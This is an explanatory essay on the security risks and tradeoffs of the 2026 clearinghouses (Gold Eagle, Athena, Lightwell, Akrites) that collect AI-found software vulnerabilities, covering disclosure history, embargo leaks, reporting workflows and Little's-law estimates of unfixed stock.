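# The risks of central bodies that collect software vulnerabilities found by AI

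## How software flaws are reported, and why central bodies exist

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do something its owner does not allow, such as reveal private files or run a stranger's code. People who find a flaw usually report it privately to whoever maintains the program, so that it can be fixed before it becomes public. Some reports first go through a hub, a public or private central body that collects unpublished reports from many sources. A clearinghouse is a hub that also checks the reports, merges duplicates, ranks them and sends them to people who can write fixes. Governments and companies set up several clearinghouses in 2026, including Gold Eagle, because AI systems had begun to find flaws faster than people could fix them.

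Central bodies save the people who find flaws and the makers of the software a lot of duplicate work. They also collect descriptions of how to break into other people's computers, which criminals and intelligence services would like to have, and their staff decide who hears of a flaw first. Following a single report helps explain why anyone accepts that risk.

### One flaw, from finder to installed fix

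In 2026 researchers at OpenAI used a model trained for security work to look for flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes one result. V8 translates a page's code into fast machine instructions, and in one situation it skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could come out as a very large number. If the page then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could wrongly assume the position was inside the list. A hostile page could then read or overwrite memory belonging to something else.

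At that point the flaw was a zero-day, meaning the software's maker did not know about it or had had no time to fix it. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a flaw. To get out of V8's inner enclosure, an exploit of this flaw would generally have needed a second flaw, which the model also found. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google. Google then wrote a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and the flaw received a public number, CVE-2026-15903.

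In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later. The finder withholds the details until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. During this period, called the embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret. Without a deadline, makers would sometimes delay indefinitely. The usual convention, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes sooner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI have both written rules for flaws they find in other people's software, in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

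The 45 days give users time to install the patch, which protects nobody until they do. A patch also reveals a good deal about the flaw, since anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see what changed. Chrome mostly updates itself, but a hospital or a factory has to test the patch, find a time to restart its machines and sometimes wait for a supplier. Poireault (2026) reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that the credit-rating firm Moody's put the median time to patch at 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using.

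### The first hubs

Unlike OpenAI, people who found software flaws in 1988 often did not know where to report them. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that used flaws in common Unix software to copy itself from machine to machine. It spread much faster than he had intended and slowed an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analysed the worm and had repairs within a day or two. They then had trouble distributing the repairs, partly because many sites had disconnected from the network and so lost their e-mail.

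Within weeks DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to run a permanent point of contact, the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC. It was the first team of its kind (CERT stood for "computer emergency response team"). Governments, universities and companies have since set up hundreds of similar teams, many called CSIRTs, for "computer security incident response team". CERT/CC gradually shifted from fighting outbreaks toward taking reports of flaws and passing them to the vendors concerned.

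Information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs, are a different kind of hub. They grew out of a May 1998 directive in which President Bill Clinton asked the private owners of critical systems, such as banks, power grids and telephone networks, to share what they knew about threats. Banks set up the first ISAC in 1999, and other industries followed. Each ISAC serves members from one industry. A member that sees an attack tells the center, whose staff can remove the member's name and warn the rest. ISACs therefore deal mostly with organizations that run software, whereas CERT/CC coordinates between those who find flaws and those who make the software. How much members share varies with money and trust.

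Neither kind of body could work well while every security company had its own name for the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, has given each publicly known flaw one number since 1999. The nonprofit MITRE runs it, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, is its only sponsor. By April 2026 it held 327,000 records and 502 organizations could assign numbers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). About 174 new records were arriving each day, up from 132 in 2025. The National Vulnerability Database, or NVD, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds a severity score and a list of affected products to CVE records. Companies use that data in tools that scan their machines for known flaws. Because CVE and NVD are public, a flaw normally appears in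 them only after its embargo ends.

### What a hub saves

The V8 flaw involved one finder and one vendor, but many flaws are in components that dozens of vendors build into their products. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL that let attackers forge security certificates. WolfSSL is a free cryptography library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. Its developers have fixed the flaw, but a router or camera that contains the old version stays vulnerable until its manufacturer ships an update, and the finder has no list of those manufacturers.

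Suppose 40 vendors use the same software component and three researchers independently find the same flaw in it. If each researcher writes to every vendor, they send 3 × 40 = 120 messages. If each researcher writes once to a central body, which then writes once to each vendor, the total is 3 + 40 = 43. In general, *f* finders and *v* vendors need *f* × *v* messages without a central body and *f* + *v* with one.

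| Finders | Vendors | Contacts without a hub | Contacts through a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 43 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 50 |

With a single finder, as in the top two rows, a hub saves no contacts. If there are 40 vendors, it still saves the finder from looking up 40 addresses. If there is only one vendor, as with V8, the hub adds a step and one more party that knows about the undisclosed flaw. A hub also helps vendors, because without one, ten finders would send each vendor ten reports of the same flaw, probably in ten styles and with ten deadlines.

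Rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same flaw, used to depend on two experts happening to look in the same place, but it is now routine. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, went through Anthropic's public ledger of its findings and counted 18 flaws that the maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The longer a finder waits to report a flaw, the more often this will happen.

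Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, have few people to handle vulnerability reports. A study of widely used projects by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, cited in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Teams that small, often made up of volunteers, have no security department to sort good reports from bad ones, and bad ones are common. Garrity gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl. Of five findings that Mythos Preview produced, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. In Patch the Planet, a program that OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits, paid researchers sort the reports and remove duplicates before a maintainer sees them, so the program acts as a small clearinghouse for the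 projects that have joined.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

The best-known case of many vendors fixing one flaw together began in early 2008, when Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS). DNS translates web addresses into the numeric addresses of machines. A server looking up a name accepted the first answer that carried the right identification number, and there were only 65,536 possible numbers. Engineers knew that an attacker might guess the number, but they had assumed that after a run of wrong guesses the attacker would have to wait a long time to try again. Kaminsky found a way to try again immediately, as often as necessary, which would let an attacker send a site's visitors to a different machine.

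The weakness was in the design, so most makers of DNS software shared it, including Microsoft, Cisco and the group behind BIND, the most widely used DNS program. Vendors could not fix it one at a time, because the first patch would have shown attackers what to try against the others. On 31 March sixteen engineers met on Microsoft's campus and agreed on a common fix. Each server would also vary a second number, the port from which it sent its question, raising the number of combinations an attacker had to guess from 65,536 to as many as a few billion. CERT/CC helped bring in the other vendors, and they all released their patches together on 8 July.

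Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 6 August, which would give administrators 29 days to install the patches, and asked other researchers not to guess in public. On 21 July the researcher Thomas Dullien published a guess that came close. The security firm Matasano, which Kaminsky had briefed in confidence, then posted a full explanation on its blog by mistake. It took the post down, but copies were already circulating, and by 23 July working exploit code was in Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing attacks.

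The vendors kept the secret for 99 days, from the meeting to the patches, without a known leak. The second embargo, meant to protect users after the patches were out, lasted 13 days instead of 29. Any capable researcher could tell from the patches where to look, and the confirmation came from someone outside the group that had to write the fixes.

### What AI changed

Finding software flaws used to be the slow part of getting them fixed. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave the makers of important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was then withholding from the public. Within about a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

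Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, gives the figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November it had 37,966 candidate flaws, had reported 5,087 to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Over those 164 days it reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more patches, or one patch for every six or seven flaws reported.

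Part of that gap arises because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and because many of the reports are recent. Outside security firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without such a review. The severity ratings are inflated too. Among the flaws whose ratings Garrity could compare in September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Even after allowing for all this, the backlog is large and growing, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

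OpenAI reports much larger numbers from a program called Daybreak. By June 2026 its scanning tool had gone through more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI says an automatic check judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. An automatic verdict on a "finding" is much weaker evidence than a confirmed vulnerability with a patch, so the 500,000 is not comparable to Anthropic's 629. The figures also differ because companies fix flaws in their own code faster than flaws reported to outside developers get fixed. Companies using one of Anthropic's public models patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributed this largely to their fixing their own code. Hubs exist to handle reports to outside developers, but a hub that only checks and routes them still leaves someone else to write the patch.

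This is roughly where the argument for bigger, more official hubs comes from. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues in an article that disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort involving governments, vendors and emergency teams. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the article's abstract.

How much time such an effort would have depends on what one measures:

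- The security company Rapid7 followed 43 serious flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026. On average exploitation began three days after public disclosure, and 71% of it fell within the first week, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.
- VulnCheck took all 495 flaws that it added to its list of exploited ones in the first half of 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives a median of 80 days from publication to known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025.
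- Google's analysts, whose series appears in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, got an average of 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025.

Google's negative numbers mean that the average attack began before a patch existed. Much of the gap between Rapid7's three days and VulnCheck's 80 probably comes from differences in their samples. VulnCheck's list includes flaws of every severity and old flaws first known to be attacked in 2026. Rapid7's number is the better guide for a hub deciding how fast to act on a serious new flaw.

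All of these figures leave out the flaws that nobody attacks, which are the great majority. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added about 1.4 exploited flaws to its list for every 100 newly published ones. The share was about the same for flaws found with AI, at 14 out of 1,061. Published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while exploited ones rose 10%. Later data show attackers gaining some ground. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Discovery has grown faster than exploitation, and the surge in exploitation that many people expected had not arrived by the autumn.

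Embargoes may offer less protection than these averages suggest. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch was out, starting from only a rough idea of the flaw. This is one person's experience, and it is unclear how often a rumor would be enough. But in 2008, some of the best people in the field needed 13 days to work out a flaw's details from a published patch. If an agent can do this from a hint, a hub that warns 40 vendors under embargo also creates 40 places where the hint could leak.

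## The clearinghouses set up in 2026

By mid-July 2026 the US government and three private groups had each announced a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. The Treasury Department leads the government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. The government has said little about how Gold Eagle works, and reports to it pass through an older platform that CISA replaced in autumn 2026. Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, runs Athena. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat sell Lightwell, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, runs Akrites.

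### What the president ordered

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 2(d) gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to form "an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The secretary had to consult CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. The NSA defends military networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it can use unfixed flaws itself.

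Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates who scans which software, so that two teams don't search the same code. It also looks for flaws itself, checks whether reported flaws are real, decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute the patches.

AI companies and the operators of critical systems such as power grids and banks join voluntarily, and the order gives Treasury no power to demand a report. It provides no new money, so agencies have to carry it out with whatever Congress has appropriated. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Treasury had not specifically requested funding for a clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The order also sets no limit on how long the clearinghouse may keep a flaw secret, and no rules on who may read about it or whether an agency may use it in the meantime.

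Gold Eagle opened on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The White House (2026) announced that it had already begun to take in and rank flaws "from across industries and sectors", but named no participating company and gave no figures. Anthropic had said it would take part. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that a senior official told reporters the administrators were still creating a system for passing flaws on without leaks. Gold Eagle was therefore collecting unfixed flaws before that system was finished.

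CISA published a fact sheet on 14 August that describes Gold Eagle more modestly, as "a software capability" that takes in large numbers of reports made with AI, checks them and merges duplicates. The description leaves out coordinating scans, finding flaws and distributing patches, which Trump also ordered in June. CISA may have been describing only its own share of the work. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, still listed faster patching among Gold Eagle's functions in September. But the part that CISA described is the only one whose workings are public in any detail.

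### Following a report through Gold Eagle

At the launch, officials said that anyone could report a flaw to Gold Eagle through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. VINCE is a website that CERT/CC built in 2020, where finders, vendors and coordinators discuss a flaw in private. By August, Gold Eagle was instead filtering AI reports before they reached VINCE, and CISA told people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE directly.

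CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks the finder to name the product and version, then describe the flaw, the conditions an attacker needs, what the attacker gains and how the finder discovered it. It also asks for a proof of concept, which is code or a procedure that shows the flaw is real, and lets the finder attach a file of up to 10 megabytes. A good report therefore contains most of what an attacker needs to build an exploit. Reports sent to Gold Eagle in bulk would need much the same content to be useful.

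A new report on VINCE gets a tracking number and the status "pending". At this point the finder and CERT/CC's coordinators can read it and ask each other questions in comments. The finder may use a pseudonym, and CERT/CC's *For Reporters* suggests using a disposable e-mail address. It is less clear who can read a report sent through Gold Eagle. Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage the clearinghouse together, and neither the order nor the launch statement specifies which of their staff may open a pending report.

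The next step is validation, which means checking that the flaw exists and matters. Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, told Cybersecurity Dive that software would use "automation and AI to analyze and prioritize reports" before CERT/CC's staff saw them. The White House official on the July call described a more hands-on process, in which a team of engineers from industry and government would rank the flaws and fix them. If that team exists as described, employees of some companies can read about unfixed flaws in other companies' products. The administration did not name the companies at the launch. It is also unclear which AI models read the reports and whose computers they run on.

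To merge duplicates, the system has to compare each new report with those already in the store. This is hard because two finders rarely describe the same flaw in the same way. One may report a crash when a program opens a certain file, while another points to the line of code that causes it. If the software treats these as two flaws, the maintainer gets two reports. Merging two different flaws that look alike is worse, because the maintainer may fix one and believe that both are gone. No error rate for this step is public. The software also has to be able to search the whole store at once, so a hub can't easily keep reports isolated from one another.

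Reports that qualify then open a case in VINCE, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CERT/CC doesn't take everything. In an older explanation of its process, CERT/CC listed the conditions it considers:

- The vendor has not answered, typically for about two weeks.
- The vendor has fixed a critical flaw without documenting the fix clearly.
- The flaw affects several vendors.
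- The flaw could do damage across a country or the world.
- The finder and the vendor need a mediator.
- The finder wants to stay anonymous.

The V8 flaw that OpenAI reported to Google would have met none of these conditions, except perhaps the one about damage, because Google was easy to reach and willing to fix it. The same is probably true of many flaws that AI models find. There is no public information on what Gold Eagle does with reports that do not become cases, or how long it keeps them.

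Once a case opens, the coordinators add the vendors they think the flaw affects, which sharply increases the number of readers. Every participant, including every vendor, can read the finder's original report, post in a shared discussion and download the attached files. A company that hears of the case from a participant can ask the coordinators to add it. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* explains that every member of a company's VINCE group can open all of the company's cases by default, although the group's administrator can restrict this.

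If a flaw affects the 40 vendors in the earlier example and each has five people in its group, 200 people can read a full description of the flaw before it is fixed, though few of them need to. That count leaves out the finder and the coordinators. CERT/CC does take care over who gets an account, and two of its staff check any user it does not already know.

In VINCE, each vendor states whether its products are affected by a flaw. By default, only the coordinators can see the answer until publication, a tighter restriction than the one on information about the flaw itself. Vendors presumably prefer this because competitors in the same case would want the information.

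Before publication the coordinators usually show the participants a draft of the vulnerability note, the public description of the flaw. By default, CERT/CC publishes the note after 45 days, half of the 90 days that Anthropic describes as usual, but the finder and the vendors can agree on a different schedule. The note includes a remedy only if there is one, so it can appear while a product is still unpatched. If a vendor never answers, CERT/CC can publish anyway. CERT/CC decides what it publishes itself, but under its rules the finder still owns the information and may make it public at any time, so the embargo depends on cooperation.

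### The move to VINCE-NT

On 17 September, two months after Gold Eagle began, CISA replaced VINCE with VINCE-NT ("New Technology") for its own work. Until then, CISA had paid for VINCE while Carnegie Mellon hosted it. CISA hosts and manages VINCE-NT itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT. CERT/CC still accepts reports on the old VINCE site.

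CISA promised a simpler form, better ranking of urgent cases, automated help with writing advisories and safer file sharing. French asked CISA what the security improvements were but had no reply by publication. Active cases were to move to the new platform over the following weeks, and a coordinator would tell the participants the date. Poireault (2026) reported in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* that inactive cases stay on the old platform.

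The US now has two platforms where people discuss unfixed flaws, one at a university and one at a federal agency. The bigger change may be in who decides which reports to accept and when to publish. Under the old arrangement, CERT/CC's staff, who work for a university and have decades of relationships with vendors, made those decisions. Federal employees now manage the cases reported to CISA. Ruggiero's account of Gold Eagle, in which software ranks the reports and hands them to CERT/CC, dates from before the switch. Gold Eagle's reports presumably now go to CISA's case managers, but neither French nor Poireault mentions the clearinghouse.

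As of early December, Treasury and CISA do not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many became cases or how many led to a patch. The omission is awkward because CISA lists better case statistics among the benefits of VINCE-NT.

### Athena, Lightwell and Akrites

The private hubs are easier to describe because their operators advertise them to attract customers or members. Chainguard, Red Hat and the Linux Foundation have each published an account of their own hub.

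| | Athena | Lightwell | Akrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Chainguard | IBM and Red Hat | Linux Foundation |
| What it handles | Members' unpublished findings in open-source software, and private fixes for them | A catalog of more than 6,500 repaired packages, and flaws that customers report | Flaws in critical open-source software |
| Who takes part | Member organizations, more than two dozen at launch | Paying subscribers | Open-source maintainers, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others |
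| What it delivers | Repaired versions for members during the 30 days before disclosure | Signed, repaired packages that customers can install without a disruptive upgrade | Fixes in the original project |

Athena is the private hub closest to a clearinghouse in the sense used here. Members send findings through an encrypted portal. Chainguard merges the duplicates, works out when each flaw entered the code and checks whether the newest version of the project has already fixed it. It then sends members a private feed of data about the flaws and builds repaired versions of the affected projects, which only members can install until the flaws are disclosed. Chainguard says it also passes lasting fixes to the projects' maintainers.

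InfoQ (2026) reports that Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said at the launch in June that Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and issued more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects. That took about a month, whereas Anthropic took more than half a year to learn of 629 patches for the flaws it had reported. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts patches from the software's maintainers, which anyone can install. Chainguard can build a patched copy by itself, and Lorenc's figure does not separate such copies from fixes that the maintainers had accepted. The coalition had then only just begun its first coordinated disclosures, so most of the 2,000 patches were probably private.

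A patch shows where to look for a flaw, so members can find the flaw 30 days early even if the private feed leaves out the details. Athena's embargo therefore depends on the discretion of everyone who can download its software. Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* lists the founding members, including the banks BNY and JPMorganChase, the network companies Cisco and Cloudflare, and the consulting firm PwC.

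Lightwell is more openly a product. IBM and Red Hat first announced it as a commitment of $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers, and ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat believe they have the answer to open source* reports that they offer it through commercial subscriptions. It went on sale in July in two forms. Lightwell Network gives subscribers the catalog of repaired packages, mostly components that programmers build into business software written in languages such as Java and Python. Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier was open only to financial companies at first, according to Bushell-Embling (2026), in *Red Hat, IBM launch open source threat remediation tool*. A bank that runs an old version of a component can get a repaired copy of that version instead of moving to a new one. This is a useful service that many companies would pay for, and it also means that IBM earns money when customers run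 versions that the original project has not fixed.

The Linux Foundation designed Akrites to fix flaws "upstream", in the original project that everyone else copies from. An upstream fix reaches even users who don't pay any company, and it spares maintainers from dealing with several companies' competing fixes for the same flaw. It is also slower, because a maintainer has to review and accept each change, and some projects no longer have one. The foundation planned to open Akrites in September. Its backers have interests of their own. Anthropic sells models that find flaws, and Microsoft's products contain a great deal of open-source code.

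When Chainguard launched Athena, it warned that fragmentation would be "slower, weaker, and more dangerous for everyone". Chainguard's Lorenc also endorsed Akrites in the Linux Foundation's announcement, so the groups do not regard each other purely as rivals. But each group merges duplicates only among the reports it receives. If *f* finders use *h* hubs that do not coordinate, and each hub writes to all *v* vendors, the number of contacts rises from *f* + *v* with one hub to *f* + *h* × *v*.

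If three finders each report to a different hub, and each hub contacts the same 40 vendors, the total is 3 + 3 × 40 = 123 contacts. The finders would need 120 contacts without any hub and 43 with a single hub. Ten finders spread over four hubs need 10 + 4 × 40 = 170 contacts, compared with 400 without a hub and 50 with one. The hubs could avoid the extra contacts by exchanging reports, but then several hubs would store each flaw.

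### Is a government hub needed?

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked several people in the field whether Gold Eagle was worth having. Alex Stamos thought it was not, saying, "The private sector is doing a great job here." Stamos is the chief security officer of Corridor, which makes security tools for AI-written code. Corridor is a founding member of Athena, so he has a stake in one of the private hubs.

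Stamos made another argument, which seems stronger to me than the first and supports a different conclusion. Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws. The Trump administration then cut CISA's staff, ended an important mechanism for working with companies and froze many of the agency's partnerships. Stamos wants the government to restore all of that. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, also saw no clear need for a separate clearinghouse when existing bodies could have been given more resources. This is a case against Gold Eagle, but it assumes that the government should do this kind of work.

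Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, was more favorable. She said of a clearinghouse that checks reports before they reach maintainers, merges duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected, "That is real value if it is executed well." But she said coordinating scans works only for those who take part, and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She also said CERT/CC had too few analysts for a program of this size, so reports might wait for weeks or months. She thought Treasury was a poor choice of leader because it lacks both the mission and the relationships of CERT/CC and CISA. There is a rationale for choosing Treasury, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Treasury's own security came into question in November, when its financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack (DiMolfetta, 2026), though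 there is no reported link to Gold Eagle.

Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, expected most people to keep reporting to vendors and maintainers first. Lorenc described Gold Eagle as "a place you go when you know something needs national coordination." This makes sense because a hub reduces the number of contacts needed mainly when many vendors share a component. Lorenc also thought that concern about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because companies had become much better at sorting real flaws from invented ones. That view fits the outside reviews of Anthropic's findings better than it fits Stenberg's experience with curl, and reports don't come only from large companies with good tools.

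Lorenc and Moussouris would both accept a small Gold Eagle that handles the cases others can't, so the disagreement with Stamos is mostly about what the government could add to such cases. One plausible answer is its knowledge of which industries foreign governments and criminal gangs are targeting, which would help vendors decide what to fix first. Another is warnings for people who belong to no coalition. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, made this point about towns and local utilities in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. A small water company is unlikely to join Athena or subscribe to Lightwell, and if it can't patch its machines, it needs advice on protecting them some other way. I find the second answer more convincing because it doesn't depend on intelligence agencies being willing to share what they know.

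But neither benefit requires the government to collect large numbers of unfixed flaws. It could rank flaws and warn small operators using what CERT/CC and the private hubs send it. The case for a large central store depends on companies choosing to contribute, and they have reasons to hesitate. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank that sends flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency, expects companies to be most reluctant to report flaws that have no fix yet, which are the ones a clearinghouse exists to handle.

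## How much a hub holds and what its theft would cost

Companies also hesitate to report unfixed flaws to a hub because thieves could steal them from it. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris asks, "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" A thief who breaks into a hub gets the flaws of everyone who reported there, rather than one company's, along with the proofs of concept that the finders attached. She advises Gold Eagle's operators to restrict access tightly and plan for a breach.

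Dan Lorenc makes a similar argument in Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses*. He calls a single pool of everyone's unpublished exploits "a skeleton key for the whole internet". He thinks a small hub is just as dangerous, because its store is still worth stealing and its operator can't pay for good defenses. Dozens of hubs would also have to negotiate overlapping embargoes with each other, and the number of pairs grows from 6 among 4 hubs to 66 among 12. He therefore expects a few large hubs to survive. He has a stake in this prediction, since he has his own hub, Athena, and presumably hopes it will be one of them.

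Lorenc also argues that a large hub does not necessarily have more to lose. A thief gets only the flaws still waiting for a fix on the day of the theft, so a hub that fixes flaws quickly can take in many and still hold few.

### The size of the stock

The unfixed stock is the set of flaws that a hub knows about and nobody has yet fixed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hub receives 1,000 real flaws a week and that each takes 10 weeks to fix. On any given day the hub holds the reports of the past 10 weeks, which is 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 flaws. If fixes took 5 weeks, it would hold 5,000. John Little, an American operations researcher, proved in 1961 that the same multiplication works when waiting times vary, as long as the store isn't growing without limit:

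unfixed stock = flaws received per week × average weeks to a fix

Little's law supports Lorenc's claim, but a hub that doubles its intake has to halve its average time to a fix just to keep its stock of unfixed vulnerabilities from growing.

Faster fixing also shortens the time a thief can use each stolen flaw. If every flaw waits 10 weeks for a fix, the 10,000 in the store have 5 weeks left on average, so a thief gets 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 flaw-weeks of use. With a 5-week wait, the store holds 5,000 flaws with 2.5 weeks left on average, which gives 12,500 flaw-weeks, a quarter as much. But waits are rarely equal. If half the flaws take 2 weeks to fix and half take 18, the average wait is still 10 weeks and the store still holds 10,000 flaws, of which 9,000 are the ones that take 18 weeks.

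Lorenc's argument is weaker when an intruder keeps access to the store. Someone who reads it for 26 weeks sees the 10,000 flaws already there and the 26,000 that arrive during that time. Halving the time it takes to fix a flaw lowers that total by 14%, from 36,000 to 31,000, although each flaw is then useful to the intruder for a shorter time.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) collects waiting times from two programs that publish them. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from independent researchers and passes them to vendors, so it is itself a hub. Its median wait has been between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. In 2026, Google's Chrome team fixed flaws from outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days, and flaws from reports that named an AI system as the finder in a median of 16 to 26 days. The table shows how many flaws a hub receiving 1,000 a week would hold at each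 of these speeds.

| Time to a fix | Unfixed stock at 1,000 flaws a week |
|---|---|
| 16–26 days (Chrome, AI named as finder) | 2,300–3,700 |
| 36–45 days (Chrome, outside reports) | 5,100–6,400 |
| 70 days (the example above) | 10,000 |
| 96–119 days (Zero Day Initiative) | 13,700–17,000 |

The Zero Day Initiative's figures cover only flaws that vendors fixed. They are also medians, while Little's law uses the average, which a few very slow fixes can push well above the median. Real stocks are therefore probably larger than those in the table.

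When reports arrive faster than fixes, a hub's store of unfixed flaws keeps growing. This is happening with the flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. Each week it sends about 149 new reports, and about 23 flaws are known to be patched. By November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them even if Anthropic reported nothing more, though unannounced fixes make the true backlog smaller. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that an outside firm reviewed first and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly, but the two groups may also differ in age and severity.

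Anthropic is a finder, not a hub, but its list of unfixed flaws would be about as useful to a thief as a hub's. Large finders hold a central store of these flaws whether or not anyone sets up a hub.

### Athena's numbers

Athena is the only new hub with public figures for both the findings it has received and the patches it has shipped. It launched on 17 June with 20,000 findings and 2,000 patches, and had more than 40,000 findings by 7 July, according to Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*. That is about 7,000 new findings a week. Only members can install a repair for the first 30 days. At the current rate, that delay alone would keep about 30,000 findings secret at any time, even if Chainguard repaired each one on the day it arrived.

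In September the figures were still "more than 40,000" findings and "more than 2,000" patches, according to a Chainguard status report reprinted in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Subtracting patches from findings would overstate the stock. A finding is only a report, and Chainguard's *Athena* counts 21,175 "validated zero days", about half the total. One patch can also cover many findings, since Chainguard repairs a library's flaws in batches. But a finding should count as part of the stock until it is disclosed, even if members already have the patch, because everyone else remains exposed until then.

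By that measure the stock grew all summer. Lorenc had expected the first disclosures about a month after the launch. They began on 28 September with about fifty findings, at least 103 days after Athena received its first 20,000. In July he had written, "if our pool is growing, we're failing." In September he acknowledged that the public had not known "how much of that we've been sitting on", and said that the slow part was responsible disclosure rather than writing fixes. He deserves credit for admitting this, but the delay shows that a hub can write fixes quickly and still fall far short of the steady flow he described.

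These findings vary in value to a thief. Chainguard rates 42% of them critical or high, and says that attackers could reach 86% over a network. But many affect only old versions of a program. For all fifty flaws in the first batch, the projects had already released a fix in their newest version, sometimes years earlier, but had never requested a CVE number. A thief could in principle find such a flaw by comparing the versions, but a stolen list would save the search and point to weaknesses that companies' scanning tools don't flag.

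### One hub, several hubs or none

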